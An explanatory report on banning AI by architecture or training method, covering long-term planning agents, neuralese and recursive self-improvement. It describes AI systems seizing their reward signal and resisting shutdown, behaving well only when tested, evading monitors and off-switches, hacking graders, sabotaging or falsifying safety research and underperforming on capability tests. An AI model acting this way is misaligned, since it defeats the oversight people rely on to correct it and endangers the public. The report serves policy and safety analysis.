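# Bans on AI development defined by architecture or training method, and how new methods escape them

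## What it means to ban AI development by method

A method-defined ban on AI development applies to a system because of how developers build it, either its architecture or its training method. The architecture is the model's structure, meaning which computations it performs and how they connect. The training method is the procedure that sets the model's internal numbers. A law against training certain systems by trial and reward would be one example. The main alternative is a capability-defined ban, which applies because of what a system can do, however it was built. The choice has some urgency because legislators in the United States and Britain have put forward bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

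### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The connection strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that determine what a sentence means. Transformer designs vary considerably. For example, Instella-MoE, an openly documented model, is a "mixture of experts" that has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word), according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

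Pre-training is the first stage of training and uses the most data. For text, it relies on self-supervised learning, in which the network predicts the next token in raw text and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Instella-MoE was pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. The largest developers run this stage for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

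Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers usually fine-tune it on worked examples first, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the result, and the procedure changes the weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. A ban on RL would therefore hold developers back more now than it would have a few years ago.

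The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the scaffold presents the current situation, the model decides which tool to use, and the scaffold manages the execution before the cycle repeats. The result is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, a model that someone calls once is not an agent but becomes one inside a loop with tools and memory.

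The last two steps have begun to merge. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) observes that developers increasingly run post-training inside the agent loop, with rewards for planning, executing and debugging over many turns. Solar Open 2, a Korean model, is a typical case. Its developers pre-trained it on 10 trillion tokens, then trained it with RL on purpose-built agent tasks in conversation, coding and office work (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

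### Other ways of building AI

Evolution strategies, which recur in arguments about method-defined bans, are a training method that makes random variants of a model, scores them, and moves towards the better ones. They vary the model's weights, whereas reinforcement learning as developers usually practise it varies the outputs. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. In their version, each round changes the weights θ to θ + (α/N) Σ Rₙεₙ, where εₙ is the random noise added to variant n, Rₙ is that variant's normalised score, N is the number of variants and α sets the size of the step. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) post-trained models of up to 14 billion parameters with a form of the technique that needs less compute.

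A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit logic, search or proof checking. Chen and colleagues' examples include SymbolicAI, in which a language model translates a request into formal terms and passes it to a solver.

Brain-inspired AI copies features of the brain, such as units that signal in discrete spikes or the brain's own learning algorithms. Developers don't have to build it from scratch. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes SpikingBrain1.0 as a pair of models, with 7 and 76 billion parameters, made with a conversion process compatible with existing language models. The line between conventional and brain-inspired AI can therefore fall within a single project.

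Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI building more capable AI, which is then better at building AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes three routes to it: better code and designs, better data, and the division of labour among many AI systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It places agents that build and train models themselves at a later stage, for which it gives no date.

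### Four things a ban can depend on

A legislator who wants to stop a dangerous project has to tie the ban to its method, the capability of the resulting system, the resources that go into it, or the developer behind it. An important property of each of these facts is when it can be known, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls its "determination time". This timing matters more for a ban on development than for a rule about release, because a ban on development is supposed to work before the dangerous system exists.

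A developer knows its method before training begins, since somebody has to write the architecture and training procedure into code. Outsiders can learn it then too, if the developer shows them the code. But the method can change, because a project passes through several stages, and its owner or a stranger who downloads the weights can add another later. An inspector who has only the finished weights cannot easily tell which procedure produced them. A method rule therefore requires a declaration at the start and checks during the run. The rule can also take the form of an approved list, where the law forbids every method that a regulator has not listed as allowed.

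Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that definitions by technical approach are precise and practicable because it is easy to establish which approach a system uses. This is surely easy for the engineers who built the system, but for a regulator it depends on access. The *California Report* warns that regulated companies left to decide for themselves whether a rule covers them may decide that it does not, as a great many did under an earlier AI policy in New York.

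Capability generally can't be measured until training is over, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, though developers can estimate it in advance and test unfinished versions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that dangerous properties, if they arise, are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to detect. A breach of a development ban defined by capability may therefore be provable only once the forbidden system exists. Drafters have tried to get round this with forecasts and presumptions. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform at a given level. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, which no one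 would want to test, and presumes that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence.

Resources are easier to foresee. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Developers budget for it beforehand, learn the running total during training, and know the final figure at the end. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. It is not always clear which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that generates artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point.

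A developer's identity and size are known before any particular training run starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. An auditor can check past spending from the accounts. Neither figure shows which of the company's projects is dangerous, so this trigger selects whom to supervise, but other rules must specify what to forbid.

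Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is hard to place in this scheme. It sounds like a method, and the proposals to ban it treat it as one, but Schuett classes it as a capability, describing it as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". A ban with that wording could cover a system that has never improved itself, while a ban on the process would cover only projects in which AI does the improving.

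### One rule and three projects

Any trigger will cover some cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's objective, and leave out some that it should have covered. Schuett calls a rule over-inclusive if it makes the first mistake and under-inclusive if it makes the second.

Suppose a country bans reinforcement learning (RL) on agents to prevent AI that pursues long-range goals beyond human control. A large company takes a frontier base model, gives it a browser, a bank account and the power to hire contractors, and uses RL to reward it for profit over simulated years of business. The ban rightly stops this project. But it also stops a graduate student from using RL to teach a tiny network to play a platform video game. The network takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, so it counts as an agent, though banning the student's project makes nobody safer. This is over-inclusion,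 which Schuett also illustrates with game-playing agents. A competitor then copies the company's project, including the simulated years and the profit score, but trains the model with evolution strategies. If those do not count as RL, the ban misses a project with the same aim and much the same danger, which is under-inclusion.

Schuett's suggested legal definition of RL is "learning a policy from reward signals that maximizes a value function". Evolution strategies learn from reward signals, but whether they meet the rest of the definition depends on what "value function" means. If it means only the expected score, the definition covers them. If it means a separate learned estimate of future reward, the definition excludes them, along with GRPO, which is one of the two predominant RL methods for language models according to Qiu and colleagues. GRPO compares several answers to the same question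 instead of using such an estimate.

Broader wording would close that gap. The If Anyone Builds It treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients (calculated directions of improvement) or by other kinds of search and learning. That definition covers the competitor, but it also covers the student, so drafters usually add a second condition, such as a minimum amount of compute. Joining conditions with "and" narrows a rule and makes under-inclusion more likely, while joining them with "or" broadens it and makes over-inclusion more likely. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 covered a model that passed either a compute threshold or a test of expected performance, so as not to miss capable models that needed little computation. The final text, according to the Institute for Law & AI, dropped the performance test and required a model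 to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost of $100 million.

How many mistakes a rule makes also depends on whose objective it is judged against. Because developers now routinely apply RL inside coding-agent loops, the invented rule would prohibit the training of ordinary programming assistants. Someone who worries only about systems like the profit-seeking business agent will call that gross over-inclusion, while someone who thinks capable agents of any sort are the danger will consider it appropriate.

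### When software enforces the rule

A court can interpret a phrase like "reinforcement learning on agents" by hearing experts and considering the law's purpose, and it can excuse a student whose work technically falls under the ban. But some enforcement of an AI ban would have to happen inside data centres, where software would monitor what the chips are doing. The If Anyone Builds It treaty, for example, provides for "chip-use verification" to distinguish permitted activity from prohibited activity. Such software needs features it can measure, and whoever chooses them in effect completes the law's definition of what is banned.

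*Strict-ish liability*, from Practical Ethics, describes an American experiment with speed limits that gives some idea of how much this can matter. Researchers gave 52 programmers the recorded speed of a car over an hour-long commute, along with the legal limits, and had each write a program to issue tickets. Although speed is a single number, the programs produced very different results. Some issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The statute does not specify whether ten seconds of speeding is one offence or many, because police officers had always decided that.

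A ban on "reinforcement learning on agents" needs measurable criteria, such as how many tool calls make a system an agent and which pattern of computation shows that RL is under way. A monitor could look for the backward pass, the step in which conventional training works out how each weight contributed to the result, but it would miss evolution strategies, which only run the model forwards and score it. The variant that Kaya and Hashemi study does this at nearly the speed of ordinary use, so the monitor could mistake a training run for customer requests. A monitor that looked for changing weights instead would also flag every harmless fine-tuning job. Developers who learn which feature the monitor uses can also design around it. The Institute for Law & AI raises that worry about compute thresholds, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes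 a target.

Supporters and critics of method-defined bans disagree on four questions. The first is whether a developer who loses one training method can get the same result from another, as the invented competitor hoped to. The second is how soon a new paradigm (a broad way of building AI, including both architecture and training method) can reach the frontier, which affects how quickly a list of banned methods goes out of date. The third is whether an inspector can tell RSI apart from ordinary AI research, which now uses AI at every stage. The fourth is how well earlier rules of this type held up, with the main precedent being the export controls that classified encryption by key length.

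## The case for banning particular designs and training methods

Some researchers want governments to forbid certain kinds of AI before anyone builds them, because they think no test of the finished system could show that it was safe. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, made this argument about what they call long-term planning agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). Other researchers have since made a related case against models whose reasoning people cannot read.

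### Long-term planning agents

The *Science* article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition does not mention reinforcement learning (RL), so it would also cover a profit-seeking business agent trained with evolution strategies, provided the agent ranked its plans by long-run profit. Michael Cohen, the lead author, nevertheless said in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that RL agents with long horizons are the central example in current research.

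Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. A model may need superhuman knowledge to predict well what a person would write next, but it uses that knowledge to reproduce choices only as good as the person's. Cohen concedes that someone might retrain an imitator towards another goal and bring out abilities it had not shown. The retrained model would no longer be a pure imitator, so the exemption depends on a model's later training as well as its original training.

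Agents with short horizons also fall outside the definition. In Cohen's own design, Boxed Myopic AI, an agent works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward available in the current episode. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect its reward for that episode. A business would find this inconvenient because the agent could not deal quickly with the outside economy.

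The definition covers some harmless systems. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make them. The ban would apply only to agents capable of escaping human control and taking over infrastructure, and governments would relax it once researchers could show that such agents were safe.

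Regulators would have to estimate which agents were that capable. Cohen suggests that they list the abilities an agent would need to escape, then work out what resources and training would produce them. Training compute is one crude proxy for those abilities. He estimated that regulators could be confident of safety below 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps the "30 something", but that range is far too wide to write into a law. *Position* (2025) favours basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. The *Science* article also calls for mandatory reporting and controls on production.

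The proposal therefore combines a design test with a capability test. A system would come under scrutiny because of how it chooses its actions, and regulators would then estimate its capability from the planned training run to decide whether the ban applies.

### Why an agent might take control of its reward

The theory behind the ban comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Cohen illustrates the problem with a magic box in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the number, software reads it, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can program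 a complete model of the real world into the agent, so it has to learn what makes the number go up.

Everything the agent sees fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the world and the hypothesis that it depends on whatever number reaches the software. The two make the same predictions until somebody interferes with the equipment. The agent could tell them apart by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward would then jump to 1, and it would have learned that controlling the signal yields more reward than improving the world. Giving it additional accurate readings of the box beforehand would not help, because they cannot refute the second hypothesis.

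An agent that controlled its reward could still be interrupted. Cohen argues that it could always lower that risk further by using more energy and resources, and that the people who might switch it off are part of the risk. He concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over human infrastructure and cause human extinction as a side effect.

An agent with a longer horizon can have more to gain by making people unable to interrupt it. Suppose it receives one point per step until someone interrupts it, and the chance of interruption at each step is one in a thousand. Over ten steps it can expect more than 9.9 points, so preventing interruption would gain it less than 0.1 points. Over a million steps it can expect only about 1,000 points, so preventing interruption would gain it about 999,000.

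The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
2. It acts rationally when deciding what is worth finding out.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is only a physical signal.
4. Experiments to separate the two hypotheses are cheap.
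5. Taking control of the signal is possible, which Cohen presumes for an agent with a wide enough range of actions unless theory rules it out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest for control, if winning is possible.

Cohen most doubts the second, third and fourth assumptions. The second could fail if, for example, a developer keeps an agent close to a policy that imitates people. The third probably fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards, since "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler theory than one involving the Earth and a computer that simulates chess. Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world, which would remove that protection.

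Critics have raised a more basic objection, that training with rewards need not produce a system that tries to get reward. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led to high scores, so an agent rewarded for winning at chess may end up trying to win at chess, not to get reward. People also learn partly by reinforcement, and most do not spend their lives trying to stimulate their brains' reward circuits. Cohen replies that people are a poor guide because they also have innate drives, and that some tasks require an agent to seek reward deliberately. If developers keep giving an agent unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times, it has to work out what raises the score and then do that.

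The video-game example shows that a very capable agent must be able to pursue a score, but it is less clear that the agent would treat its reward the same way while running a business. Cohen expects a strategy that works in new settings to spread to others, which is plausible but remains a prediction about how training will turn out. Still, a supporter of the ban can argue that nobody can show that a particular agent would not seize its reward, and that is enough without proving that every such agent would.

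### Why testing cannot clear such an agent

Building an agent to see what it does when it has a chance to escape is risky if the chance is real, because the agent may succeed. If the chance is simulated, the test works only when the agent believes the simulation. An agent that recognises the test can infer that people will deploy it only if it passes, so it has reason to behave well whether or not it would do so later.

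Success with weaker agents would not remove the problem. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that even if researchers published hundreds of papers over several years showing that such tests worked on the most advanced agents of the time, none of the results would apply to the first agent that detected it was being tested. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models already sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and that this can affect how they behave.

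In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen also doubts the usual alternatives to testing. He argues that having a person approve each action adds little, since an agent seeking power would already need to avoid actions that look suspicious. An off-switch fails if the agent has secretly started another program to continue its work. Weaker AI systems might supervise the agent, but if they are also RL agents, it can take over the reward system and offer them more reward than any human could.

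For these reasons, supporters want the rule to apply before an agent is built. Tests still have some value under this argument, because although passing one does not show that an agent is safe, failing one shows that it is dangerous. The argument depends on inspectors being able to see only what the agent does. If they could follow its reasoning, they might catch it deciding to behave well for the test.

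### Restricting models that reason in numbers

Inspectors can partly follow a model's reasoning today because of how transformers work. To produce each token, a transformer passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Later layers can send results back to earlier ones only by writing a token, which then enters the first layer with the rest of the text. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through written text, called the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues, from several leading AI companies and research institutes, conclude that transformers must use this text as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. People can usually understand it because the models learned their language from human writing.

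In latent reasoning, informally called "neuralese", developers feed a model's internal numbers straight back into it, so it can work through many steps without putting any of them into words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes other designs with a similar effect, including text diffusion models and designs that compress information from earlier tokens into a hidden vector. The attraction is efficiency, which developers get in exchange for a readable chain of thought, according to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026).

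The written chain of reasoning has already proved useful. Korbak and colleagues cite models that exploited flaws in their training scores and wrote remarks such as "Let's hack" as they did so. Reading the chain can also reveal that a model has noticed it is being tested. But a model may leave out the incriminating part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues do not call for a ban. They ask developers to consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a readable chain, and to document the decision if they deploy the model.

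The debate became more heated in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

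Participants in an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, compared two commitments a developer could make: not to train neuralese models at all, or to keep its models sufficiently monitorable by whatever technique works. One participant preferred the first, architectural commitment while frontier companies are competing. As with other method rules, a developer can check compliance before training, whereas people can still argue about whether a model is "sufficiently monitorable" after the company has paid to train it.

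Even the promise about architecture would need a threshold, because designs vary in how much they depend on written reasoning. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops one possible proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In a companion proposal, Redwood Research asks companies to report externally verified information about how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning, or hidden communication between copies of a model. The proposal covers only disclosure, but enforcing a ban would require the same information.

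Companies may be reluctant to share architectural details. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic would "generally seek" to share them with outside evaluators when the details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, while warning of a high risk of leaks. Some developers, however, have let the evaluator METR read raw chains of thought during a pilot assessment.

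Laboratories' commitments so far mostly concern training. Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide reasoning that looks harmful. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes a weaker recommendation, that developers should "all else equal" prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice. Both are voluntary restrictions on a training method, and a developer could follow them while adopting an architecture that writes no chain of thought.

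An architectural ban would have the opposite gap. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a written chain of thought, but so does making the base model better at predicting text. They also found that RL and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in the chain. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A ban on neuralese would remove one threat to readable reasoning, while ordinary progress would continue to erode it, more slowly.

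Other measures may make a ban unnecessary. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can train models to write more informative chains of thought, but it leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Inspectors may also be able to read some latent reasoning directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites an experiment in which a probe of a latent-reasoning model's internal numbers detected misaligned reasoning behind an innocent-looking answer. That model had a deliberately planted backdoor, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model that developed bad aims on its own.

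Much depends on the "monitorability tax", the performance a developer gives up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. An agreement among companies would be fairly easy to sustain if the tax were small, but the larger it is, the more a company would gain by breaking the agreement. Nobody has published a good estimate for frontier models. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that reading a model's chain of thought could become more important as AI takes on higher-stakes work. But one of the three, in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, was undecided about how far to push policies that preserve monitorability and thought they might backfire.

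### What supporters would permit

Supporters of these bans do not want to stop all advanced AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors propose an alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain the world rather than act in it. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Scientists could use it in research, and developers could use it to judge whether an agent's proposed action is too risky to allow. Bengio and his co-authors also hope it could help people build more intelligent systems safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

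A system that answers questions could still acquire goals if its answers changed the world and its training rewarded the changes. One proposed safeguard is a training objective that does not depend on real-world interactions. Another is to limit the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Choosing an answer for its effects would then earn the system no reward.

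These precautions apply only to the model, so its owner could still put it to other uses. A scaffold could use a Scientist AI to predict which of a thousand business plans would earn the most over ten years, carry out that plan, and repeat the process every morning. The combined system would fit the *Science* article's definition of a long-term planning agent, even though the model alone would not. A ban that permits Scientist AI would therefore have to cover both how developers train the model and what they build around it.

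### The objection that everyone uses reinforcement learning

The main objection to banning agents of this kind is that the ban could cover too many systems. Developers train most current frontier models with RL, so a ban that covered all of them would stop much of the industry.

In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen answered that chatbots are technically RL agents, but "not very strong ones", because their strength comes from imitating human text. That was a reasonable description of many chatbots in September 2024, but it is now out of date. Korbak and colleagues note that in the older approach nearly all the training pressure came from data that people had produced or judged, while reasoning models rely heavily on RL that rewards correct outcomes. The exemption for imitators now covers few frontier models.

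Supporters can still reply that the ban has two further conditions, since it applies only to systems that are designed to pursue goals over a long time and that might be able to escape human control. A coding assistant that learned from hour-long tasks would probably not meet the first condition, and a small agent that managed a warehouse for years would not meet the second. However, the definition doesn't say how long a "long" horizon is, so the first condition will exempt fewer products as developers train agents on longer jobs. Cohen accepts that the rule would catch some harmless systems. He doubts that anyone can yet define the dangerous ones precisely, and he thinks it is too dangerous for governments to wait until someone can.

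This reply makes the ban more coherent, but it also means giving up more, since the banned agents would be among the most capable and profitable. In a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) said that the known ways of removing an agent's incentive to take control, such as imitation and short horizons, seem unavoidably to make it less capable. He concluded that countries would have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. In his earlier essay, he put the chance that every wealthy country would pass suitable laws at 30% and the chance that governments would successfully enforce them at 20%, and he called both figures deliberately generous.

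## The case for banning recursive self-improvement

Other proposals would forbid or slow recursive self-improvement (RSI), a way of making AI systems, rather than forbid a kind of system, such as long-term planning agents. Protesters, members of Congress and the head of a leading AI company all want some limit on RSI, though they disagree about how much AI research the limit should stop.

### Why supporters single out this process

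The main worry is speed. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people do. Suppose researchers take 12 months to build one generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. Ten generations would then take just under two years instead of ten, and the last five would take about three weeks in total. An inspector who visited every three months could find one model on one visit and its fifth successor on the next.

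Nobody knows whether real research would speed up like this. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe two ways it might happen. AI agents could improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving algorithms, or a model could generate training data, learn from it, and generate better data. They call both hypotheses speculative and say rapid, cheap self-improvement may never happen.

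Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks recursive self-improvement has already started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also concerned about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet. Faster progress also leaves developers less time to correct a fault before it appears in a more capable system.

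Automation could also weaken oversight even if it didn't speed up research. Clymer and colleagues, who drew on a two-day workshop of 20 experts, point out that AI agents doing a company's research would have many chances to sabotage it. They could plant dangerous goals in the training data they generate, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report another model's bad behaviour. They could also use chips meant for ordinary experiments to run unauthorised research. A company whose staff no longer followed the details would find these things hard to notice and hard to undo.

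Supporters think that rules introduced after this point may come too late. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before public release and had no way to track those that companies used internally for research. A company could therefore build several generations of models before an official saw one. A stolen model that could improve itself would also become more dangerous after the theft. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so they treat the arrival of strong research agents as a deadline.

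*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would forbid superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do. Ban RSI, a protest campaign, doubts that governments could stop at the threshold of superintelligence, because nobody knows where it lies and a pause right at the edge would be fragile. The campaign would prefer a full, coordinated pause now, but considers a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) an easier first step that would let progress continue at its current pace but keep it from accelerating.

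### From I. J. Good to a red line

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off a rapid series of improvements. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) cites Good's essay as an early version of a standard account of AI catastrophe, in which a system improves itself repeatedly until nobody can control it.

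In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, responded to this worry by proposing a red line that no AI should improve itself or any other AI unless people explicitly approved the work and assisted with it. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who signs off a training run that agents designed has approved it explicitly, perhaps without understanding it. Requiring assistance makes the rule stricter, but even restarting a crashed server would count as assistance.

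The demand spread quickly in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit RSI until research had made it safe, and the Future of Life Institute's policy director repeated the call (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect and two other organisations also asked governments to limit RSI (*Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). A limit, unlike a complete ban, needs a common threshold, or companies in different countries will stop at different points. In December a California state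 senator introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills*).

### What the proposals would forbid

Four proposals are specific enough to compare. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a federal bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September. Ban RSI has published its preferred rule. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legislative "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and adopted a weaker one at Anthropic. Clymer and colleagues recommend safeguards but no prohibition.

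| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act, as Stan describes it | No models that recursively self-improve, or that independently alter their main goals or the controls that confine them and shut them down, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | A property of the model | Whether building a separate successor counts, and how much human involvement takes a project outside the ban |
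| Ban RSI | No use of models stronger than today's for AI research at large companies, except safety work that clearly adds no power | A use of the model | Which companies are large, whose models set the baseline, and where safety work ends |
| Amodei | No use of a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days (proposed law) or 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | A delay | How large an advance is significant, and when the clock starts |
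| Clymer and colleagues | Four safeguards, which developers should have ready before AI automates most research or can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | The extent of automation and a rate of progress | Who measures progress, and what happens to a developer that is not ready |

Khanna's bill goes well beyond RSI. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. If the agency were created and had good access, it could settle many doubtful cases through licensing. The wording of the ban still matters because it determines what companies must stop doing in the meantime.

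### Whose improvement counts

The phrase "self-improvement" describes current practice poorly. When a company uses Claude to write the code for its next model, it creates a new model and leaves the old one unchanged. A lawyer could argue that no model has improved itself. The scientists' red line avoids this problem by covering improvements to "other AI systems", but the summary of Khanna's bill refers to models that recursively self-improve. Under a narrow reading, that wording would not cover the activity that worries Amodei.

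A literal reading could also cover too much. A model that generates training data, learns from it and then generates better data is improving itself fairly directly. Arguably, any model that learns by RL from its own scored attempts is too. The bill's text might deal with both problems by defining RSI to include work on successors and exclude ordinary training.

The bill would also have to specify how much human involvement takes a project outside the ban. Fortune reports that some leading companies count any contribution from AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban using the broad definition would immediately stop work at every large AI company, while one using the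 narrow definition might not stop anything yet, even though Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development.

Amodei therefore treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models for chores such as writing code to filter data. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. Amodei thinks that full RSI would be dangerous for any company to carry out, and that legislators need a principled place to draw a line between the two ends.

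### Where to draw the line

Ban RSI sets the limit at the strength of today's models. Companies could keep using these models for AI research without restriction, but could not use stronger ones for it. The campaign suggests measuring strength by cost and by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Cost matters because a company could run far more copies of a cheaper model. To enforce the rule, governments would require stronger models to have safeguards that stop anyone, including the company's own staff, from using them for AI research. Companies already try to stop people from using models for hacking in much the same way. Testers would attack the safeguards to check that they worked.

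This rule is simple to explain, and a government could adopt it without agreeing on how dangerous RSI is. But the baseline is ambiguous. The campaign refers in one place to the models that companies "have today", which could give each company its own limit and leave the leader with a permanently better research tool than its rivals. Elsewhere it refers to today's AI in general. Either way, a regulator would need to know about unreleased models, and Whitesides's office notes that the most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. A company might also make a new model perform badly on the tests to stay under the limit. Ban RSI acknowledges this and makes its measure conditional on companies not doing it.

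Freezing the model would not entirely stop research from speeding up either. A company could write a better scaffold for the old model, or buy more chips and run more copies. Ban RSI predicts that research under its rule would look the same as it does today. That seems too strong, though a fixed model should at least remove the part of the acceleration that comes from each generation being cleverer than the last.

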